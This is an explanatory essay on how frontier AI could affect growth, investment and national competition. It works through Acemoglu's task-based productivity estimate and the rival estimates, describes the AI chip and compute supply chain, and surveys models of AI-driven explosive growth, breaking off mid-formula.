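# How frontier AI could affect economic growth, investment and competition between nations

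## How frontier AI bears on growth, investment and a country's position

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the first in a series of government summits on AI that began in 2023, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, interpret an image and work through a proof, whereas older AI programs did one job, such as playing chess. The standard for frontier AI rises every year, and a model that met it in 2023 now falls far short.

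The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Frontier systems can also complete long programming tasks on their own. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated that the leading model of February 2026 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. Models still do less well at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

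### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services produced within a country in a given period. Only final products count, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Imports are excluded because they were produced in another country.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a small example. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they achieved about 1.8 times as much per hour. This was a pilot on a single programming task, whereas a national productivity figure averages over every kind of work, including much that AI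 hardly affects.

Output per hour can rise simply because people have more equipment to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that effect out. It is output beyond what the amounts of labour and capital explain, and economists read it as a measure of efficiency and technology. The usual textbook equation is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is hours worked and $A$ is TFP. In growth rates it becomes a sum:

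$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

If firms pay workers what their last hour adds to output, the weight $1-\alpha$ equals the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. Suppose the labour share is 60%, capital grows by 3% a year, hours by 0.5% and TFP by 1% (invented but realistic numbers). GDP then grows by 1 + (0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 2.5%. Labour productivity grows by 2%, half from TFP and half from the extra capital behind each hour of work.

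AI can affect this sum in more than one way. Software that lets the same office handle more insurance claims raises $A$, while a new data centre raises $K$. If AI takes over tasks that people used to do, $\alpha$ may rise, which shifts income from wages to profits. Workers can still become richer while their share shrinks. For example, if total pay rises by 5% and national income by 10%, a labour share of 60% falls to about 57%.

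Statisticians calculate total factor productivity (TFP) as the remainder after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, and it responds late to new technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* attributes many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, and therefore treats TFP as a poor early indicator of AI's effect. A weak productivity figure in 2026 is thus only modest evidence against a large effect later, and it is not evidence for one.

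### A higher level and a faster rate

Most estimates of what AI will do for the economy concern the level of GDP: how much larger the economy will be at some date than it would have been without AI. The bank Goldman Sachs, for instance, estimated in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year. (A percentage point is the unit for a change in a rate: growth that goes from 2% to 3% rises by one percentage point.)

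An economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches about 122 after ten years. With the AI gain, it grows by about 2.7% a year and reaches about 130. If the gain ends there and growth drops back to 2%, the economy stays 7% larger than it would have been, permanently. If AI instead raises the growth rate by the same 0.7 points for good, the economy is more than 22% larger than it would have been after thirty years, and the gap keeps widening. The two paths are identical for the first ten years, so nobody could tell from that decade's growth figures which path the economy was on.

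Confusing a rise in the level of GDP with a rise in its annual growth rate can produce enormous errors. The White House cites a 2024 study by Aldasoro and colleagues, which puts American GDP 20% to 45% higher after ten years, and a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that the economy would grow by 45% a year if machines could do every human task. The upper figure from Aldasoro and colleagues amounts to nearly 4 extra percentage points of growth a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Growing at Hanson's rate for ten years would multiply the size of the economy by about 41.

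### Three channels from AI to the economy

AI can raise the productivity of workers and capital, but only to the extent that firms use it. Use is growing. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of its business customers, found that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5 times per active user between April and November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4 times. OpenAI sells these models, and its request counts don't measure whether customers produced more.

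*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That index tracks the price of a token, the fragment of text by which companies meter use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task, so the cost of completing a task can rise even as the price per token falls. The OECD also expects large gains only where firms build AI into their core processes, which requires new skills, better data and a reorganisation of work, all of which take time.

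Companies have to put up buildings, buy chips and connect power before anyone can use a new AI system. This capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) can raise GDP before the system makes any worker more productive. AI-related investment came to about 4.9% of American GDP in 2025, according to an estimate in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

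Two rules of national accounting limit how much such spending adds to growth. First, statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If an American company pays $100 for a server made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $100, so the purchase adds to Taiwan's GDP but not to America's. The wages of the electricians who install the server in Virginia do count toward American GDP. Second, growth depends on the change in spending. A company that spends $100 billion every year supports the level of GDP, but after the first year it adds to growth only if it spends more.

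AI can raise GDP through investment and through productivity, and the two effects are easy to confuse. The White House compares the lift that AI investment gave to American GDP in early 2025 with published estimates of AI's long-run effect, and concludes that the lift seemingly rules out the lowest estimates. That inference is weak because the long-run estimates concern what AI adds to output once firms use it, while spending on data centre construction drops out of GDP when the construction stops, whatever the finished centres are worth.

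The countries that own the models, chips, energy or finance get the profits from AI, the taxes on those profits and the bargaining power that comes with controlling something scarce. Countries without much of an AI industry can still become more productive by adopting the technology, as the OECD points out, but they capture only a limited share of the rents (profits above what a competitive market would allow). They also depend on foreign suppliers, who may raise prices, suffer outages or reserve their best models for selected customers. Foreign governments may also restrict supply through export controls, which are legal limits on selling named goods or technology to named countries or buyers.

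GDP is a poor guide to this ownership channel because it measures where production happens, not who owns it. A data centre in the Gulf owned by an American company adds to the host country's GDP, while the profit goes to the American owners. National accounts also leave out bargaining power, so a small country that makes a part nobody else can make has far more leverage than its output suggests.

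### From chip design to users

Frost and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into five layers: compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), infrastructure such as data centres, data tools, models, and the applications people use. A few countries hold most of the upstream layers, and compute alone is spread across several of them.

The supply chain for AI chips begins with design, where the United States leads. Nvidia, an American company, had about 90% of the 2023 market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculation, according to the OECD brief. But Nvidia does not make its own chips. The credit insurer Atradius reports that the most advanced ones come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which need machines from ASML in the Netherlands that print microscopic circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each AI processor also needs fast memory beside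 it. Rootnodes, in *The Geography of Compute*, a personal blog and so a weaker source, says that two South Korean firms make most of that memory, and that Japan supplies much of the tooling and silicon wafers and about half of the light-sensitive chemicals.

The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which belong to a few American cloud companies known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The White House puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74% in May 2025. The underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the figure is rough, but the United States clearly leads. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity and money, which gives the Gulf states a way to take part. The United Arab Emirates is building sites with OpenAI and Nvidia, and Qatar invests in data centres.

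American and Chinese developers produce the vast majority of leading models. Competition is stronger among model developers than among chipmakers. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and most held that position for only a few months. Chinese developers still rely on American hardware, which was used to train almost all the Chinese models in the White House data.

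AI use is widespread but uneven. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Users made up more than half the population in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United States dominates chips and data centres, but it accounted for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic in the 2025 figures that the White House cites.

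The number of AI firms in a country is a misleading guide to its importance in the AI supply chain. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) identified 1,246 firms worth more than $500 million that produce AI or its inputs. Nearly 700 are in the United States and around 250 in China. Taiwan has 20 and South Korea 15, fewer than Israel or the United Kingdom, but they rank directly after the United States, China and the euro area by the total value of their AI firms. Both specialise in compute. AI firms in the euro area, Canada, Israel and Singapore lean towards applications. Customers can often find another supplier of applications, but chipmakers that lose access to ASML's most advanced machines can't replace them because no other company makes them.

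## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on output, and the estimates that disagree

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Other economists have put different numbers into his formula and got ten times as much. The formula is short enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to see where they disagree.

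### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a letter, resetting a password or diagnosing a cough. AI may take over a task completely or help a worker do it faster. Either way the task gets cheaper. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, turns those savings into a gain for the whole economy:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\,\pi_i$$

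Here $s_i$ is the share of GDP spent on task $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the proportion by which its cost falls. Suppose that $5 of every $100 of GDP is spent on drafting letters, and AI makes each letter 10% cheaper. The same letters now cost $4.50, and the people and machines that the other 50 cents paid for can make something else, so TFP rises by 0.5%.

The theorem leaves out the later effects of workers moving to other tasks and prices adjusting. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes in a competitive economy, because firms have already placed workers so that one more hour is worth about the same in every task. Moving a few hours between tasks therefore gains almost nothing.

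The shortcut is less reliable for large changes, because tasks depend on one another. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still needs client meetings and court dates. Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input or product can replace another. Acemoglu uses a value of about 0.5 for tasks. When the elasticity is below one, a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further saving on it adds less to total output.

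### The four inputs

The formula needs the share of GDP in tasks that AI will profitably affect, and the average cost saving in those tasks. Acemoglu builds each from two numbers:

$$\underbrace{0.20 \times 0.23}_{4.6\%\text{ of GDP}} \times \underbrace{0.27 \times 0.535}_{14.4\%\text{ saving}} \approx 0.0066$$

The 20% is the share of work that AI could do at all. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from an American database of occupations by how much of each task AI could perform. The ratings included what AI could do with extra software that nobody had built yet. Acemoglu dropped every task rated 50% or less and weighted the rest by wages.

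Much of that work would cost more to automate than it would save. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied their figure to every kind of AI because he had no equivalent for language models. He concedes that this step is not "innocuous", and it is probably the weakest in the calculation.

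The 27% saving in labour costs is the average from two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer service staff at a real company, where an AI assistant sped up the work by 14%. In a third experiment, programmers with GitHub's Copilot finished 56% faster. Acemoglu left it out because the programmers all wrote the same standard program, of a kind that Copilot was well suited to. Including it would raise his estimate to 0.89%.

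Finally, labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so a 27% saving on labour cuts total costs by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is too high, because the experiments tested what he calls easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple way to reach it. Boiling an egg is easy in this sense. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because there are many possible causes and no large, reliable record of correct answers for AI to learn from. He classes about 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumes a labour saving of only 7% for the rest, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%. No experiment had measured the hard tasks, so the 7% is a guess, set at half the customer service figure.

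### From TFP to GDP

If AI makes firms more efficient, they also have a reason to buy more equipment, and that raises GDP further. Acemoglu's first assumption is that capital grows in step with output. The growth equation from the previous section, with hours worked unchanged, then becomes

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

With a capital share $\alpha$ of 43%, the 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP, and the lower TFP figure of 0.53% becomes 0.93%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation such as robots, Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 1.4% to 1.56%. He doesn't count this further increase as a benefit to consumers, because people have to consume less to pay for the extra machines.

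### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of its four inputs. They also kept Acemoglu's labour share, but cite it as 57%, while his published paper has 53.5%. They got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and moves to their result. The fourth column changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Acemoglu's values, while the last column adds up the changes row by row.

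| Input | Acemoglu's value | Aghion and Bunel's value | TFP gain, this change alone | TFP gain, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could do | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The first row matters most and is the least well supported. The 60% comes from a study of workers' abilities, not their tasks, and does not measure a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the corresponding share of GDP is similar.

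Their second change has held up better. They assumed that computing costs would fall 22% a year, which would make half of the exposed tasks worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips don't make automation cheaper by the same amount, because firms also pay for programming and data. But the OECD's price index for language models dropped by about half each year between January 2024 and April 2026. Even if newer systems use many more tokens per task, a constant 23% now looks too low for the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate over the decade.

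For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel included the programming experiment and used the gain of about 25% that the customer service staff reached after a few months with the assistant. The lowest and highest values in the literature gave them a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also made estimates from history, without these inputs. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe.

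Arnon (2025) made a smaller change in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a paper for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He used the same ratings as Acemoglu but put the exposed share at 40%. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands and scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50% and 90% of it. Acemoglu took the score to mean 50% and left these tasks out, while Arnon followed the band's definition and included them, which seems the better reading.

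Doubling the exposed share alone doubles the TFP gain to 1.3%. Arnon also assumed that the labour saving would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and that firms would adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted computers and cloud services. He estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades.

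Goldman Sachs used a different kind of model for its estimate. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) judged that AI could automate a quarter of American work. In their main scenario, about 7% of workers lose their jobs to AI, but most find new jobs that are only slightly less productive, and other workers get more done. This raises annual labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted AI.

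The bank's well-known figure of 7% is for world GDP. For the United States, the bank expects about 15%, according to the news report *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. Acemoglu's formula gives 15% only with much larger inputs. If firms automate 25% of all work and still save 27% on labour, TFP rises by 3.6% and GDP by 6.3%. With the same share of work automated, reaching 15% takes a labour saving of about 64%. A saving that large is not absurd, because the experiments measured people who worked faster with help, whereas a firm that hands a whole task to AI saves most of the wages.

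The 1.5 points are the effect AI could have after wide adoption, and Hatzius and colleagues did not include them in the bank's forecasts at the time. Their estimates ranged from 0.3 to 3 points, depending mainly on how difficult a task AI can handle. Goldman Sachs' later forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, puts the boost to American growth at only 0.4 points by 2034.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimate even further from Acemoglu's. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, the paper estimates that AI would raise GDP by 20% to 45% after ten years. At Acemoglu's average saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect about 80% of the economy to raise GDP by 20%, and could not raise it by 45% even if it affected every task.

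The gap therefore comes from more than one input. Aldasoro and colleagues model AI as a permanent rise in productivity that varies by industry. Each industry sells to others and responds to their demand, and higher productivity leads to more investment. In their results, an industry's own exposure to AI has surprisingly little effect on its long-run growth, because total demand and the prices of its inputs matter more. The Council notes that the 20% to 45% range assumes that AI affects every industry at least a little. The links between industries are real, but the size of the result still depends on the initial productivity gain, whose size the other economists dispute.

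### The Council's table

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists most of these estimates in one table, but not Aghion and Bunel's. The table also includes estimates from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, the consultancies McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers, and a study by Alonso and colleagues. The study's result depends on whether AI replaces mainly skilled or unskilled workers.

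| Estimate | Rise in the level of GDP | Period | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% | 10 years | US |
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | 1.5% | 10 years | US |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8% to 4% | 8 years | US |
| McKinsey | 2.4% to 4.1% | Long run | World |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7% to 19.5% | Long run | US |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1% to 15% | 10 years | World |
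| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% | 10 years | US |

The estimates in the table are less comparable than they look. Penn Wharton's GDP figure is close to the top of Acemoglu's range, but its TFP gain is more than twice his, because Arnon gives 1.5% for both TFP and GDP and so adds nothing for extra capital. The table gives Goldman Sachs's figure for the world, which is closer to the low estimates than its 15% for the United States. The PricewaterhouseCoopers range starts at 1% in the table and at 8% in the Council's own text.

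The table above leaves out the Council's last entry, Robin Hanson's calculation for an economy in which machines can do every human task. That case belongs with the models of explosive growth.

Official forecasts also vary. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* reports that OECD economists applied Acemoglu's framework industry by industry and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries where much of the work is exposed to AI, such as the United States. The top of that range assumes that AI becomes more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did, according to the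 economics blog Conversable Economist.

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's inputs are dated. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers' Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3. Both were far weaker than today's agents.

Better models have a limited effect on the result if they only do the same tasks more cheaply. If AI did all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of GDP for free, TFP would rise by 2.5%. Larger gains require AI to take on more of the economy, and Acemoglu agrees that the share of tasks is the only input that could change his answer much. Newer models probably raise that share, since they can handle work that the 2023 models could not.

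*AI Economics* reports that applying the same framework to data on how people use Anthropic's models gives 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That is at least ten times Acemoglu's estimate. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the savings in these data are probably larger than a typical firm would get.

Acemoglu also gives reasons to expect AI's effects to come slowly. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms tend to be slow to adopt it. Reorganising a company around a new technology is also expensive, and one study he cites found that digital technology took at least 20 years to pay off. The first argument is weaker now, because a survey that Arnon cites found that 26% of American workers were already using generative AI at work in late 2024. The second is still strong, because a hospital or an insurer may need years to change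 how it works, even if its workers can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

Another objection is that in Acemoglu's calculation a task becomes 14.4% cheaper once and then stays at that price. Jones and Tonetti argue that the main gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Suppose the tasks in Acemoglu's 4.6% of GDP became 10% cheaper every year (an invented figure). They would add about 0.46% to TFP in the first year alone, more than two thirds of his total for the decade. The gain would shrink later, as those tasks took up less of total spending. Acemoglu discusses improvements in work that machines already do, but he leaves them out because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. That is a good reason to ignore them at the start of the decade, but it becomes weaker as AI takes over more work.

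The largest omissions from Acemoglu's estimate are new tasks, new products and faster research. He accepts that new tasks could matter more than all the cost savings he counts, but he leaves them out because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is more interested in automating work and selling advertisements. He would expect larger gains from AI that gave electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information when they needed it.

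Acemoglu leaves out research because he thought large advances in science were unlikely to matter within ten years. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 make that assumption harder to defend, although a proof does not raise GDP by itself. Aghion and Bunel, who also leave research out of their estimate, similarly point out that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. The next section covers models of how much growth could speed up if research does.

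### When more output is not a gain

Acemoglu also questions whether all the extra output would make people better off. AI can create products that earn money but harm their users, such as manipulative advertising or addictive social media, and GDP still includes the revenue.

Acemoglu tries to quantify this using an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on American college students. On average, students wanted $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else stayed on, but they would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network, including themselves, off the platform. They use it largely because others do. He concludes that each $53 of revenue comes with a net loss of $19, or about 36 cents per dollar.

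He then adds up the revenue of the big social media and advertising companies and the spending on cyberattacks and on defences against them, and gets about 2% of American GDP. If AI created new activity of that size and kind, GDP would rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.72%. (One line of the published paper has 0.072%, a misprint.)

The calculation is very rough. It applies college students' feelings about two apps to an industry that includes Google search, which most people find useful, and Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive". But the principle that GDP can rise without making people better off doesn't depend on these numbers. For example, spending on defence against AI-assisted hackers raises GDP even if it leaves everyone no safer than before.

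GDP can also miss benefits. Arnon lists changes in product quality among the things his model does not capture. If a patient gets a better diagnosis for the same fee, the improvement may not appear in GDP at all.

### American productivity and pay in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years. The average for the last decade was 1.8%, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

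The extra 0.3 points may not be due to AI, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons such as recessions, hiring and the mix of industries. If AI did account for all of it, the effect would be larger than Acemoglu expects and smaller than Aghion and Bunel expect.

A rough calculation shows how long it would take to tell the estimates apart. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by about one point (an invented but plausible figure). The average of $n$ years then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ points, and a change in the trend is clear when it is about twice that size. A boost of 1.5 points a year, as in the Goldman Sachs scenario, would be clear within about two years of starting. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take almost nine years. Acemoglu's GDP gain of about 0.12 points a year would take more than 250, so the national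 figures could never confirm it, though they could fail to show anything larger.

Most of the estimates also predict very little effect in 2026. Arnon estimates that AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expects the first measurable effect in 2027. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 could therefore mean either that AI's effect will be small or that a large effect has not yet arrived.

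How much AI raises output matters for public finances. Axios describes a scenario in which economists calculated that productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, with full employment, would cut the US budget deficit in 2035 from 6.2% of GDP to 3.7%. If a government budgets for the high estimates but growth matches Acemoglu's lower one, it will have to borrow to cover the shortfall.

The fall in the labour share looks more dramatic. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production, in the third quarter of 2026. *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that the year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. Acemoglu predicts a falling labour share, but he expects AI to raise capital's share by only about 0.3 percentage points over ten years. If AI caused much of the recent decline,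 its effect is already larger than he predicted, though nobody has shown that it did. Hatzius and colleagues cite research finding that technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new work since the 1980s, long before chatbots. Anything else that raised profits would also lower the labour share.

Studies of firms and workers measure AI's effects more directly, but they disagree. The White House summarises three from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Gimbel and colleagues found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. Johnston and Makridis found that employment fell where AI could replace workers directly and rose in other industries that rely on tasks AI can do. Arnon found that employment in jobs that AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in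 2021, but these make up only about 1% of all jobs.

All four studies measure jobs, while the estimates are about output. A software company that hires fewer junior programmers may be producing far more with AI, or it may be cutting costs after hiring too many people. A 2026 study by Bick and colleagues, which Conversable Economist also describes, found that workers use AI more at companies that manage their staff well, so gains might spread slowly. METR's pilot found a large gain on one programming task, but it can't show how many other tasks will see similar gains, and the result of Acemoglu's formula depends most on that number.

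Comparing industries would test these estimates better than looking at the national average. Arnon estimates that AI could do about 75% of office and administrative work but less than 3% of cleaning and grounds maintenance. If the high estimates are right, within a few years productivity should be growing faster in industries with a lot of office work than in others, even if national productivity growth still looks normal.

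## Growth when AI does the research: models of acceleration and their limits

The ten-year estimates mostly leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Conversable Economist points out that average American income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. Some economists think AI could raise growth to 10% a year, which would double income every seven years, or even to 30%, which would double it in under three.

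### Research effort and harder ideas

Models of long-run growth usually include an equation for how fast a society finds new ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used one of this kind in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A simple version is

$$g_A = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, which can stand for TFP, and $g_A$ is its growth rate. $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below one. The parameter $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

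Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ from earlier research. With those values, once $A$ has doubled, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Sustaining 1% annual growth in $A$ therefore requires research effort to grow by 3% a year. World research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which can sustain growth in $A$ of at most 1.7% a year. Even that rate can't last, because the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever.

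Machines remove that limit, since a richer society can buy more of them. Suppose AI does all the research and a fixed share of GDP pays for it. Research effort then grows as fast as output. Output grows faster than $A$, because firms also add capital, and the formula from the previous section gives $g_Y = g_A/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the capital share. Growth speeds up if each 1% rise in $A$ pays for more extra research than the next 1% requires:

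$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} > \beta \qquad (\text{with } \lambda = 1)$$

With a capital share of 40%, a 1% rise in $A$ pays for 1.7% more research, but the next 1% rise needs 3% more. Growth therefore fades, even though AI does all the research. If machines also took over about 44% of the work that people now do in the rest of the economy, the capital share would reach two thirds and growth would just sustain itself. With a higher share than that, growth accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps rising until something outside the equation stops it.

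### Machines that build machines

Growth can also rise a lot even if AI invents nothing. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines gets less from each additional one because it runs short of people to work with them. If machines can do every job, that shortage disappears and output grows in proportion to capital. The growth rate is then the share of output that society invests, times the output from each dollar of capital, minus the rate of depreciation.

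In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy invests 20% of GDP, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and produces $0.40 of annual output per dollar of capital. If that capital could run without workers, the economy would grow by (0.20 × 0.4) − 0.05 = 3% a year, an ordinary rate. But a hypothetical robot that costs $50,000 and does $50,000 of work a year would produce $1 of annual output per dollar of capital. An economy of such robots would grow by (0.20 × 1) − 0.05 = 15% a year, and faster as robots got cheaper.

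Robin Hanson's 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes how the economy could grow by 45% a year without AI speeding up research. Its model takes the pace of technological improvement as given. Computers keep getting cheaper and take over jobs one at a time. Wages rise at first, because cheap machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The result assumes that the cost of replacing a worker falls as computer prices have, which is more plausible for accountants than for plumbers.

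Trammell and Korinek review this literature and find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone, as in the example above where growth fades. They leave open whether wages would rise or fall, because workers would get a shrinking share of rapidly growing output.

### Feedback between technologies

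The simple equation treats research as a single activity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better chips, for example, make it cheaper to run the AI that improves software. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from these two effects outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

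*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks if automation is equal in every sector, far below the 44% in the example above. One reason is that diminishing returns have been much weaker in chip research than elsewhere, so automating it has an unusually large effect. The 13% threshold therefore depends on chips continuing to improve as they did in the past, which is uncertain because transistors are already close to the size of a few dozen atoms.

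Progress in AI software could accelerate before the rest of the economy does. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. Better software can run on existing chips within days, whereas producing more chips requires building factories.

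Whether the software loop accelerates depends on the return to research, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If the return is above one, each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency and progress accelerates, while a return below one means progress slows. The software also has to take less compute to run. If AI becomes more capable but takes just as much compute to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed number can't produce exponential growth.

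Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, combines compute, automation and growth in one simulation. Investors decide how much of the economy's output to spend on chips and on improving hardware and algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. In GATE's standard runs, growth accelerates well before AI can do every job, and the best course for investors is to spend far more than AI companies were spending in 2025. But the user has to specify how much compute it would take to automate all work, which nobody knows. This makes GATE much more useful for testing how the results change with the assumptions than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

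### What a fifth of the economy for free is worth

Critics of these models don't deny that AI could become extremely capable. They doubt that doing some tasks extremely well can compensate for doing others slowly. The disagreement is mostly about the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the simple example above it is one, so plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, and they write total output as

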